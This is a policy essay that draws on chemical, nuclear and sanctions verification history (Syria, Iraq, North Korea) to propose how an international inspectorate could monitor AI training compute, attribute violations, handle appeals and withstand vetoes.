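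Governments have chosen milder steps instead. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain ran its own criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used. Ukraine has had three technical assistance visits, which confirmed that a riot-control agent was present on the battlefield. In March 2026 France and other members filed a request for clarification, which the accused state must answer within ten days. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France wrote to the council about it again in May. The request was probably part of the five-country initiative on Russian violations that Ukraine supported at the council's March session, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the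 United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain called on the Sudanese government to finish its own investigation into reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

The missions that replaced challenge inspections in Syria relied on the government's consent, and members never negotiated the missions' terms of reference. The missions could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and Trapp argues that this made it easier for critics to accuse them of bias.

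Long disuse also leaves practical gaps. In May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had still not named the airport or border post where inspectors should arrive. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) put the number at 55 three years earlier. At that pace, it would take about 38 more years for every member to name one. Another 107 members had provided no information on radio frequencies for the inspection team. An AI body could require visas, entry points and equipment approvals before a state's membership takes effect.

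Challenge inspections, which the 2022 update calls a key deterrent, did not deter Syria. In May 2026, inspectors working with the country's new government found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions from Bashar al-Assad's time, according to *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026). The right to request these inspections may have deterred other governments, but nobody can observe that. The procedure seems unlikely to deter much, since every potential violator has seen it go unused for almost three decades.

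The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let the OPCW's secretariat start an investigation on its own. A compute inspectorate with the same limit could not investigate even an obvious anomaly in its data until a government complained.

### Triggers that need no accuser

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students met at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for a two-day research sprint on lessons from older treaties. One resulting study, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The researchers sorted inspectors into three types: those the parties send to each other, those from an organisation the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

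In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Inspectors from an organisation carried out 4.9% of the verification mechanisms in those treaties and 47.4% in multilateral ones. These inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties.

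The researchers therefore propose an AI treaty organisation with three parts. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that operators volunteer. On-site inspections would follow up anomalies and requests from states, and the largest facilities would get routine visits. Certain anomalies in computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another. The researchers also think a multilateral treaty should protect states' own monitoring, as the bilateral ones did. North Korea's case supports this, because satellite pictures had shown the IAEA where to look.

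The figures support this design less than they first appear to. If each of the 99 mechanisms was either bilateral or multilateral, the percentages fit only one split, in which 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones had institutional inspectors. The tenfold difference therefore depends on three bilateral cases, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so they are not independent examples, and a common pattern is not necessarily a successful one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask what inspections a treaty would need if states agreed to one, and do not claim that their proposal is politically achievable.

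They also say that states avoid requesting challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful protector. That fits Syria, which had Russia's support. But no state has faced a challenge inspection, with or without a protector, so protection can't be the only reason.

No existing treaty provides a full precedent for the automatic trigger. The test-ban organisation's sensor network, which the researchers take as a model, detects explosions automatically, but under the treaty a state must still request an inspection and win a council vote. Their proposal would remove both steps.

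The main technical problem is false alarms. Suppose the network watches 500 data centres and each produces one false alarm every 100 weeks. Inspectors would face about 260 false alarms a year, more than all the chemical plant inspections the OPCW planned for 2025. They should therefore respond to an anomaly by requesting data within a day, then checking remotely, and visit only if neither step explains it. It may be hard to hire people who can judge the explanations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

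Automatic triggers would also move the political argument to an earlier stage, when governments would quarrel over who sets the limits, much as Russia demanded a list of the factors behind the IAEA's inspection plans. Members could settle the limits in a technical annex after testing them on data centres in several countries, including rivals. The loss of a site's monitoring signal should itself count as an anomaly. This trigger should need little argument, because without it a state could avoid all the others by unplugging the sensor.

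Some monitoring needs no consent. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She judged them on technical, institutional and political feasibility, and on how soon they could be ready. The IAEA compares what states report, what its inspectors collect and what it learns from other sources.

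Of the three tools Krawec discusses at length, she rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's version searches the web for news, research papers and company announcements, updates twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by AI developers a middle rating, because companies would have to agree to it. She rates compulsory hardware inventories lowest, which need an authority with the power to demand them.

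These are one researcher's judgements about the near future, but the order is probably right. It is awkward for a compute treaty because the tools that nobody can block are most useful for deciding where to look, and are the least able to establish how many chips a site holds or what those chips were used for last month.

### What a monitoring gap costs

The damage from a blocked inspection depends on how many chips go unwatched and for how long. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak speed perform:

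10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

The table multiplies this rate by some of the delays described so far.

| Length of the gap | What takes that long | FLOP that 10,000 chips can perform |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Council's deadline for stopping a challenge inspection | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 days | Normal notice for an IAEA board meeting | 10²⁴ |
| 10 days | Deadline for answering a request for clarification | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
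| 51 days | North Korea, from the request to the finding | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | One quarterly reporting period | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 15 months | Iran, from the first loss of inspections to the referral | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

These are upper limits because they assume that the operator devotes every chip to one forbidden run. Most data centres spend much of their time serving customers, but inspectors who could not observe the site cannot rule out the worst case. A site with 10,000 chips is not large, yet it could pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in 29 days, and could have gone well past a 10²⁶ threshold in the time the IAEA's board took to refer Iran.

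A charter can turn the calculation round and ask how long a gap members are prepared to tolerate:

longest tolerable gap = tolerated FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × share of peak speed)

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and members accept that a tenth of it, 10²⁵, might go unrecorded. At 40% of peak speed, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could go unmonitored for about 290 days before reaching that limit, one with 10,000 for 29 days, one with 100,000 for three days, and one with a million for seven hours.

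The count should cover all of a state's unmonitored chips, not each site separately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that operators could spread a large run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Together, twenty such sites would have the same three-day limit as one site with 100,000 chips. Lowering the threshold also shortens the limit. If members lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ to keep up with better algorithms, 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in three days.

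### Taking the board off the critical path

Even an emergency board meeting at three days' notice uses up the whole allowance of a site with 100,000 chips. So the treaty has to authorise routine monitoring permanently, and the secretariat needs the power to follow up anomalies before the board meets. The board would then review the secretariat's actions and could stop them only by a large majority.

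A workable timetable might start when a site's signal fails:

- Within 24 hours, the operator restores the signal or explains the failure, and preserves all its records.
- Within 72 hours, inspectors arrive at the site.
- Within seven days, the board meets to hear the secretariat and the state concerned. Inspectors carry on unless three quarters of the members vote to stop them.

If inspectors did not get in during the seven days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP unrecorded. Members might accept that gap, since it is about a quarter of a 10²⁶ threshold. A site with a million H100-equivalents could complete two threshold-sized runs in the same week.

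The largest sites therefore need people or equipment present at all times. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, some thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Resident inspectors do not need a trigger because they are already on site. A state can still expel them, but everyone would know when it did.

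Records also need protection before inspectors enter the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, a state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them through the site's perimeter. Removing tonnes of chemicals in that time is hard to hide, and the state must log vehicles leaving the site, but deleting a training log takes seconds. The duty to preserve records should start with the first notice of an inspection, and breaching it should be a separate violation.

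The board would keep slower business that quarterly meetings can handle, such as reviewing the trigger limits, hearing complaints about inspectors and approving new monitoring methods. None of this would stop a state from shutting inspectors out, as North Korea did. But the body would have evidence up to the hour of the refusal, and would know how much computing power the state might be hiding.

### Rebuilding the record after a gap

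When inspectors return, they can recount the chips against the register, but they must also find out how the chips were used in the meantime. Inspectors in North Korea had an advantage, because plutonium and its waste carry signs of their history. For computing, inspectors need records made at the time.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | Grid company | When the site ran at high load | Says little about the type of work; misses private generators |
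| Sealed meters and network recorders | On site, under the body's seals | When chips worked together on large jobs | The state can destroy them |
| Job logs | Operator | Which jobs ran, for whom and for how long | The operator can rewrite them |
| Saved snapshots of models | Operator | Whether a declared run really took place as described | Checking needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Staff and internal papers | Company and government | Projects that nobody declared | Witnesses need protection |

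The operator's logs are much more useful if nobody can change them later without being detected. Each day the operator could send the secretariat a cryptographic fingerprint of that day's log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone edits a single line. If the state withholds the logs during a dispute and hands them over a year later, inspectors can use the fingerprints to check that they are the originals. The operator could have entered false jobs from the start, so inspectors would still compare the logs with the electricity data and rerun a random sample of the jobs.

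Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre does not have to explain every chip-hour, only enough of them that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed. In 15 months, 10,000 such chips provide about 110 million chip-hours. To rule out a run of that size, the operator would need to prove what the chips were doing for at least 40 million of those hours, or 36%. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the share rises to 94%, which the operator probably could not prove after a long gap unless monitoring equipment had kept recording throughout.

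Rerunning jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust. The state will not want its companies' code on a foreign machine, and inspectors cannot rely on a machine that the state controls. Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre would be hard to create and that work on it needs to start early. It would have to exist before a gap opens, since two governments in a dispute are unlikely to agree on how to build one.

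In Syria, the missing history came largely from witnesses and documents. After Assad's fall in December 2024, the OPCW interviewed experts from the former national authority, examined documents and visited places that the old government had never declared. Samples from one location showed traces of nerve agents. This work became possible only under a government that wanted the truth to come out, after what the director-general called 12 years of obstruction and deception. A compute inspectorate could prepare for a similar change of government by keeping its unanswered questions, old chip registers and unmatched log fingerprints for decades.

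## Deciding who may find a violation, and on what evidence

Once inspectors have assembled a record, someone has to decide what it proves. Inspectors can report facts, such as that a data centre ran 40,000 chips as a single cluster for six weeks. They or another body may then name whoever was responsible, perhaps the site's owner, a foreign customer or the army. A political body may then declare that a state has broken the treaty. Most disputes are about who was responsible and whether a state broke the treaty, because an accused government can still blame someone else when only the facts are reported.

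| Act | Question | Example from Syria | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting facts | What happened? | A cylinder released chlorine near a hospital | 40,000 chips worked on one job for six weeks |
| Naming the responsible party | Who did it? | An air force helicopter dropped the cylinder | A ministry rented the cluster through a private company |
| Declaring a breach | Did a state break its duties? | Syria kept and used banned weapons | The state hid a run above the training threshold |

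In chemical weapons cases, identifying the government behind an attack almost settles whether it broke the treaty, because no state may use such weapons. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), members noted that Syria's attacks showed "by direct implication" that it had not declared and destroyed its whole arsenal. AI cases would leave more to argue about because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and a government could dispute that judgement before anyone had accused it of a violation.

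### How Russia ended the joint investigation in Syria

The OPCW's fact-finding mission began investigating attacks in Syria in 2014. It could say whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who (UN News, 2018). In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to name the attackers. Russia and the United States both supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks in two places. Their most serious finding concerned Khan Shaykhun, where the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people on 4 April 2017.

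The investigators' mandate ran until 17 November 2017, and they were due to report on Khan Shaykhun on 26 October. The United States pressed for a vote on renewal two days before the report. Russia wanted to read the report first, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Britain replied that an early vote would keep the investigators' future separate from their findings. Russia lost a motion to adjourn and then vetoed the extension.

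The report blamed Syria, and Russia attacked its methods. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and they lacked a full chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each piece of evidence. Some governments that wanted the investigation to continue also had doubts. Egypt called for site visits and Ethiopia questioned some of the conclusions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. On 16 November, Russia vetoed another one-year extension. Its own draft resolution, which would have sent investigators to the site, won only four votes.

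The next day Japan proposed extending the mandate by thirty days, during which the UN secretary-general would suggest changes to the methods. Egypt and Kazakhstan voted for this, but Russia vetoed it and the mandate expired at midnight, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records. The complaints about method deserved an answer, but Russia rejected a plan to produce one, which suggests that it objected more to the verdict than to the methods.

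The fact-finding mission kept confirming attacks, but nobody had the authority to say who was behind them. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, called this a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

### The vote of June 2018

Eleven governments, including Britain, France and the United States, then took the matter to the OPCW's conference, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*. The conference adopted the British-led decision by 82 votes to 24, passing the required two-thirds of those voting, or 71. But only 42% of the OPCW's 193 members voted for it, and China, India and South Africa voted against.

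| Date | Who voted | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint investigation by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by a year, revised text | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it with Russia's changes to its methods | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
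| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW conference | Let the secretariat name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| October 2018 | OPCW council | Approve the 2019 budget | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed by one vote |
| November 2018 | OPCW conference | Have a working group review the new power | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| November 2018 | OPCW conference | Approve the 2019 budget | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
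| 21 April 2021 | OPCW conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |

The decision required the OPCW's secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the fact-finding mission had confirmed but the joint investigation had not covered. Elsewhere, the director-general may help identify perpetrators only at the request of a country investigating an attack on its own territory. The difference matters in Ukraine, where, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes, the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons. OPCW teams have since confirmed the presence of a riot-control agent there without saying who used it.

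Russia claimed that the conference had exceeded its powers under the convention, arguing that only the Security Council may coerce states and that attribution is part of that power. Iran said that the convention does not give the secretariat the task of attribution. Other opponents argued that the change needed a formal amendment, which any one member could have blocked. Supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the conference make decisions on any matter within the convention's scope.

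The text favours the supporters. A report that names an air force compels no one to act, so it is hard to call it coercion. The convention's verification annex also requires investigators to report anything they learn that might identify the origin of a chemical weapon, and the 2018 decision uses the same wording. But the conference inferred a breach by Syria from the joint investigation's findings, which weakens the claim that naming attackers is only a matter of fact. The conference could have asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the legal question, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but it never did.

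### Budgets, suspension and a new government

The losing side then opposed a budget that included the new investigators. The OPCW's council fell one vote short of approving it in October 2018, so the conference had to pass it in November. Members also failed to agree on a final report at that month's review conference. McLeish describes three camps there: supporters of the June decision, opponents, and a quiet group that either had no strong view or saw nothing to gain by speaking. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence had expelled Russian spies who were preparing to break into the OPCW's networks.

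The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019, 19 months after the joint investigation ended. Its first report blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In response, the council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its chemical weapons and resolve 19 open questions about its earlier declaration. Syria made no progress, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its rights to vote and hold office (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights in this way before.

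President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The new government admitted the team and in September 2025 handed over documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the team's investigations. In January, the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The fact-finding mission had taken more than five years to confirm that attack. The team opened its case two years later and needed almost two more to finish it. It named those responsible nine years and three months after the attack.

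That same month, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites might have belonged to Syria's weapons programme, in addition to the 26 Assad's government had declared. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites.

The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) notes that, under the 2021 terms, Syria would regain its rights only when the director-general reported that it had completed every measure the council had demanded. The new government was unlikely to meet that condition soon, because it was still finding out what it had inherited. So the conference allowed the council to review the suspension, and on 9 July 2026 the council lifted it by consensus. The council cited a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported. In August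 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria now wants a timetable for ending the special measures that still apply to it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

### What the full membership gained and lost

Because governments moved the decision out of the Security Council, no single state could end the investigation. By early 2026 the team had blamed Assad's forces for six attacks, according to the monitoring group SNHR. It also blamed the Islamic State group for another. In 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, which confirmed the conference's 2018 statement that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Votes against also fell from 24 in June 2018 to 15 in April 2021, although abstentions rose from 26 to 34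 and the tallies do not show why.

But a vote in The Hague could not get investigators into Syria. Assad's government kept the team out until it fell, and losing its voting rights did not visibly change its behaviour. UN sanctions still depended on the Security Council. The decision also led to years of contested votes in the organisation on matters that members had usually settled by consensus.

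The change was probably worth it in Syria's case, since otherwise nobody would have named the attackers. A similar change would be riskier for a compute treaty, because Syria had few means of hurting the OPCW, while the United States or China could cripple a compute body by leaving after a lost vote. A safer course is to give the secretariat the power to name responsible parties in the treaty itself, before there is a suspect. Members would then vote only on whether a state had broken its duties.

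### How the inspectors in Iraq lost their standing

Investigators can also lose their authority because of whom they work with. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. They also supplied intelligence, including photographs from American U-2 spy planes and information from Israel. By the mid-1990s some inspectors were carrying listening equipment to learn how Iraq moved material to keep them from finding it.

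UNSCOM had good reason to want this help, because Iraq was deceiving it. But the guards who hid weapons documents also protected the president, so listening to them could also reveal how they protected him. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, suspended most cooperation on 5 August 1998 and ended it on 31 October. Five days later, all 15 members of the Security Council, including Russia and China, condemned the decision.

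That unity did not last. In mid-December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. He withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, and US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked on the inspection teams. UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq, and even governments that believed Iraq was cheating now had trouble defending them.

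In December 1999 the Council voted 11 to none to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea, became chairman. He accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return.

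The new inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003. Blix later said that they had found something at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence services, and had found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, examined documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger and told the Security Council that they were fake. The agency's independence made that conclusion believable, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq within two weeks.

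### The right to contest a finding

An accused state usually has a chance to comment but little chance to appeal. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW must show the inspected state a draft of the report and attach the state's written comments to the final version. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team repeatedly asked Assad's government for evidence and considered its claim that opponents had staged attacks. But the OPCW both wrote the findings and judged the objections to them. Under nuclear safeguards, a state cannot take the IAEA board's most important type of finding to arbitration, as Iran's agreement shows.

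*Who watches the watchers*, a 2026 essay that grew out of a hackathon, suggests that this imbalance is common. Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi, a member of its team, coded 128 arms control agreements from Uppsala University's database for access (the authority to inspect), burden (duties to report and comply) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, while recourse lagged behind both. Multilateral agreements offered more consultation than bilateral ones but weaker powers to inspect.

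Part of this pattern follows from how treaties work. An inspection clause usually brings reporting duties, so access and burden would rise together even if nobody meant to concentrate power. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of the agreements in the same database provide for no oversight, so roughly 50 of the 128 produce no findings to contest. Many of the strictest agreements were between Washington and Moscow, and either could respond to an accusation it disliked by inspecting its accuser or leaving the treaty, without needing an appeal.

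The essay acknowledges that the coding records whether a mechanism exists, not whom it affects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore looks mild, although its inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. The essay argues that lopsided regimes do not last, citing India, which rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. But almost every other state joined, and the treaty has been in force since 1970. The coding does not test whether agreements with better recourse survive longer. The case for an appeal therefore rests mostly on fairness, and on the hope that a state that can appeal will be slower to attack the mandate.

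### Handling tips about hidden data centres

A compute inspectorate would still need intelligence to find undeclared sites. UNMOVIC's rule that it could receive information from governments but give none back is a good start. A small office could take tips from any member and record their sources without revealing them to the inspectors. Governments that get nothing back may share less, but that would do less harm than a scandal like UNSCOM's.

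Inspectors also need to know how far to trust a tip. If *p* is the chance that a tip is right, *d* the chance that a check detects a real hidden site, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags an innocent building, then after a positive check:

chance that the tip is right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one tip in ten is right, and satellite images of a building's cooling equipment detect 90% of hidden data centres but also flag 10% of ordinary buildings. A positive image raises the chance that the tip is right from 10% to only 50%. A second positive result from an equally accurate check, such as the grid company's records, raises it to 90%, but only if the two checks are independent. Two satellite images from the government that supplied the tip would add much less.

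A charter could therefore let a tip start an inspection but never count as evidence of a breach. Any finding would have to be based on material that inspectors collected or checked themselves and can show to the accused state. Some true accusations would fail, but the body would avoid the complaint Tariq Rauf made about secret evidence at the IAEA.

### Judging workloads that inspectors cannot see

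Secret workloads are a harder problem for inspectors than hidden buildings. A government may admit that a cluster exists but refuse to say what it does, because the work is military or part of a company's most valuable project. According to War on the Rocks, each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves some uncertainty. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a partial solution that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with privacy-preserving computations at a mutually trusted site. Such a system might confirm that a job stayed below the FLOP threshold without revealing the model.

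Until that equipment works, inspectors will sometimes be unable to tell whether a run was legal. They should be able to report a third verdict, "not established", because having to choose between compliance and breach would push them to guess. Under the charter, that verdict could lead to closer monitoring but no penalty. If a state refuses to use a tool it had already accepted, members could treat the refusal as a breach.

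### Separate teams and published methods

The OPCW gives fact-finding and attribution to different teams, and a compute inspectorate could divide the work further. A site team would collect meter readings and logs, and sign for each item. Analysts elsewhere would study the data without seeing the company's code or, where possible, knowing the data's country of origin. Two laboratories in different countries could rerun the same sample of a training job, much as the OPCW sends parts of a chemical sample to separate laboratories. A separate group would judge from the evidence who was responsible. This would take more people and time, but a spy on one team would learn less, and a biased official could do less damage.

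The Kafr Zeita report shows how much detail investigators can publish. The team stated its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. It tested four explanations, two of which involved staging. It reviewed 53 witness statements, had specialists simulate more than 40,000 trajectories for the cylinder, and used nine outside experts who had not worked on the incident before. An AI verification body could publish a similar account, but it should not disclose which parts of a training run it will check next.

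Published methods should also cover disagreement among staff. In 2019 someone leaked an assessment by an OPCW inspector who thought two chlorine cylinders in Douma, near Damascus, had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia used the document to attack the official report. The attribution team examined the staging theory and rejected it, but not until January 2023. If the rules had let the inspector attach a signed dissent to the original report, with a reply from his colleagues, the leak would have done less harm.

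### An appeal panel with deadlines

Members could choose a standing list of technical experts and lawyers before any case arises, and draw five by lot for each appeal, leaving out nationals of the accused state and of any state that supplied a tip. A possible timetable runs from the day the secretariat sends its draft:

- By day 10, the accused state replies and hands over any evidence it wants considered.
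- By day 14, the secretariat publishes its findings with the reply attached.
- By day 21, the state may appeal.
- By day 42, the panel decides.

The panel would ask whether inspectors stayed within the mandate, followed their published methods and had enough evidence for their conclusions. It would not decide whether the treaty is fair or what penalty to impose. If it upheld the appeal, the secretariat would have to correct or withdraw the finding, and the board could not vote on the original version.

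Monitoring has to continue throughout an appeal, because a state that could switch off the meters by appealing would appeal every time. In 42 days, the 50,000-chip site in the earlier example could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 70% of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

The rules should also say what happens if the panel misses a deadline. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had at most 90 days to decide a case, but it often took longer, and it stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Losing governments could then leave a dispute unresolved by filing an appeal that no one could hear. If an AI panel missed its deadline, the secretariat's finding should go to the board with the accused state's objections attached. It is unfair for that state to lose its independent review through no fault of its own, but without this rule, any member able to paralyse the panel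 could protect every violator.

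## Protecting renewal dates, budgets and appointments

The treaty that established the WTO's Appellate Body remains in force and unamended, but the body has had no members since November 2020. A compute inspectorate could also stop functioning with its mandate intact if governments refused to renew it, fund it or fill its posts. Such refusals attract less attention than a vote against inspections, and under many charters one government can block these decisions alone.

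### How Russia closed the North Korea panel

The UN Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor its sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes. The secretary-general appointed its eight members. They analysed evidence of violations and proposed people and companies for the sanctions list, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The sanctions had no end date, but the panel's mandate lasted only a year, so the Council had to vote every spring to renew it.

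Early in 2024, the UN panel of experts on North Korea sanctions said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia (Bottollier-Depois, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*, 2024). The United States had proposed extending the panel's mandate for another year. Council members postponed the vote from 22 March to allow more negotiation, which apparently produced no new text (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal*, 2024). On 28 March, 13 members voted for the extension, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (Associated Press, 2024). The panel closed on 30 April.

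Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the sanctions "irrelevant", and Russia complained that the panel dealt with trivial matters. Russia had also wanted the sanctions themselves to require yearly renewal. It could not lift them alone, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed any repeal, but it could end the monitoring alone, because the panel would expire unless the Security Council voted to renew it. States therefore still have a legal duty to enforce the sanctions, but no UN experts check whether they do.

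As with the joint investigation in Syria, the mandate came up for renewal while investigators were working on something that could embarrass Russia or its ally. Yearly renewal makes this overlap likely, because a busy investigative body nearly always has an awkward case open.

### What eleven governments could replace

In October 2024, eleven governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work outside the UN. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

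| | UN panel of experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Eight experts, including Russian and Chinese nationals | Eleven governments, without Russia or China |
| Access | None inside North Korea; could question any government and examine seized cargo by permission | None inside North Korea; uses its members' information and open sources |
| Legal standing | A Security Council mandate, with a call on all states to cooperate | An agreement among its members, which binds nobody else |
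| Reports | At least one a year to the Council | Three by September 2026: military cooperation with Russia, cybercrime, and workers abroad |

The newest report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), shows that a group of willing states can do substantial work. The team warned 35 countries before publication and included their replies when they added something new. It estimates that North Korea has 35,600 to 101,280 labourers abroad, according to the members' statement in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026). Nearly all are in China and Russia, and they and others earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

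The upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower one. Some of that uncertainty probably arises because the two main host countries did not cooperate, although the UN panel also struggled to get their cooperation. Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea calls the team a "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference. North Korea would have rejected a UN report as well, but the team's membership makes the charge of bias more persuasive to governments outside the dispute.

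Some governments still use the reports. In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But those governments were already inclined to act, and the team's members keep asking the Security Council to restore the old panel with its former strength and structure.

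The team that replaced the panel published its first report in May 2025, 13 months after the panel closed. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A coalition that replaced a compute inspectorate could collect export records and satellite images, but if the United States or China stayed out, it would see very little of what the chips in that country were doing.

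### The monitors who left Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia and the United States, and decides by consensus. In March 2014 all of them agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The mission grew to several hundred monitors, who recorded ceasefire violations in the east. Members later renewed its mandate a year at a time.

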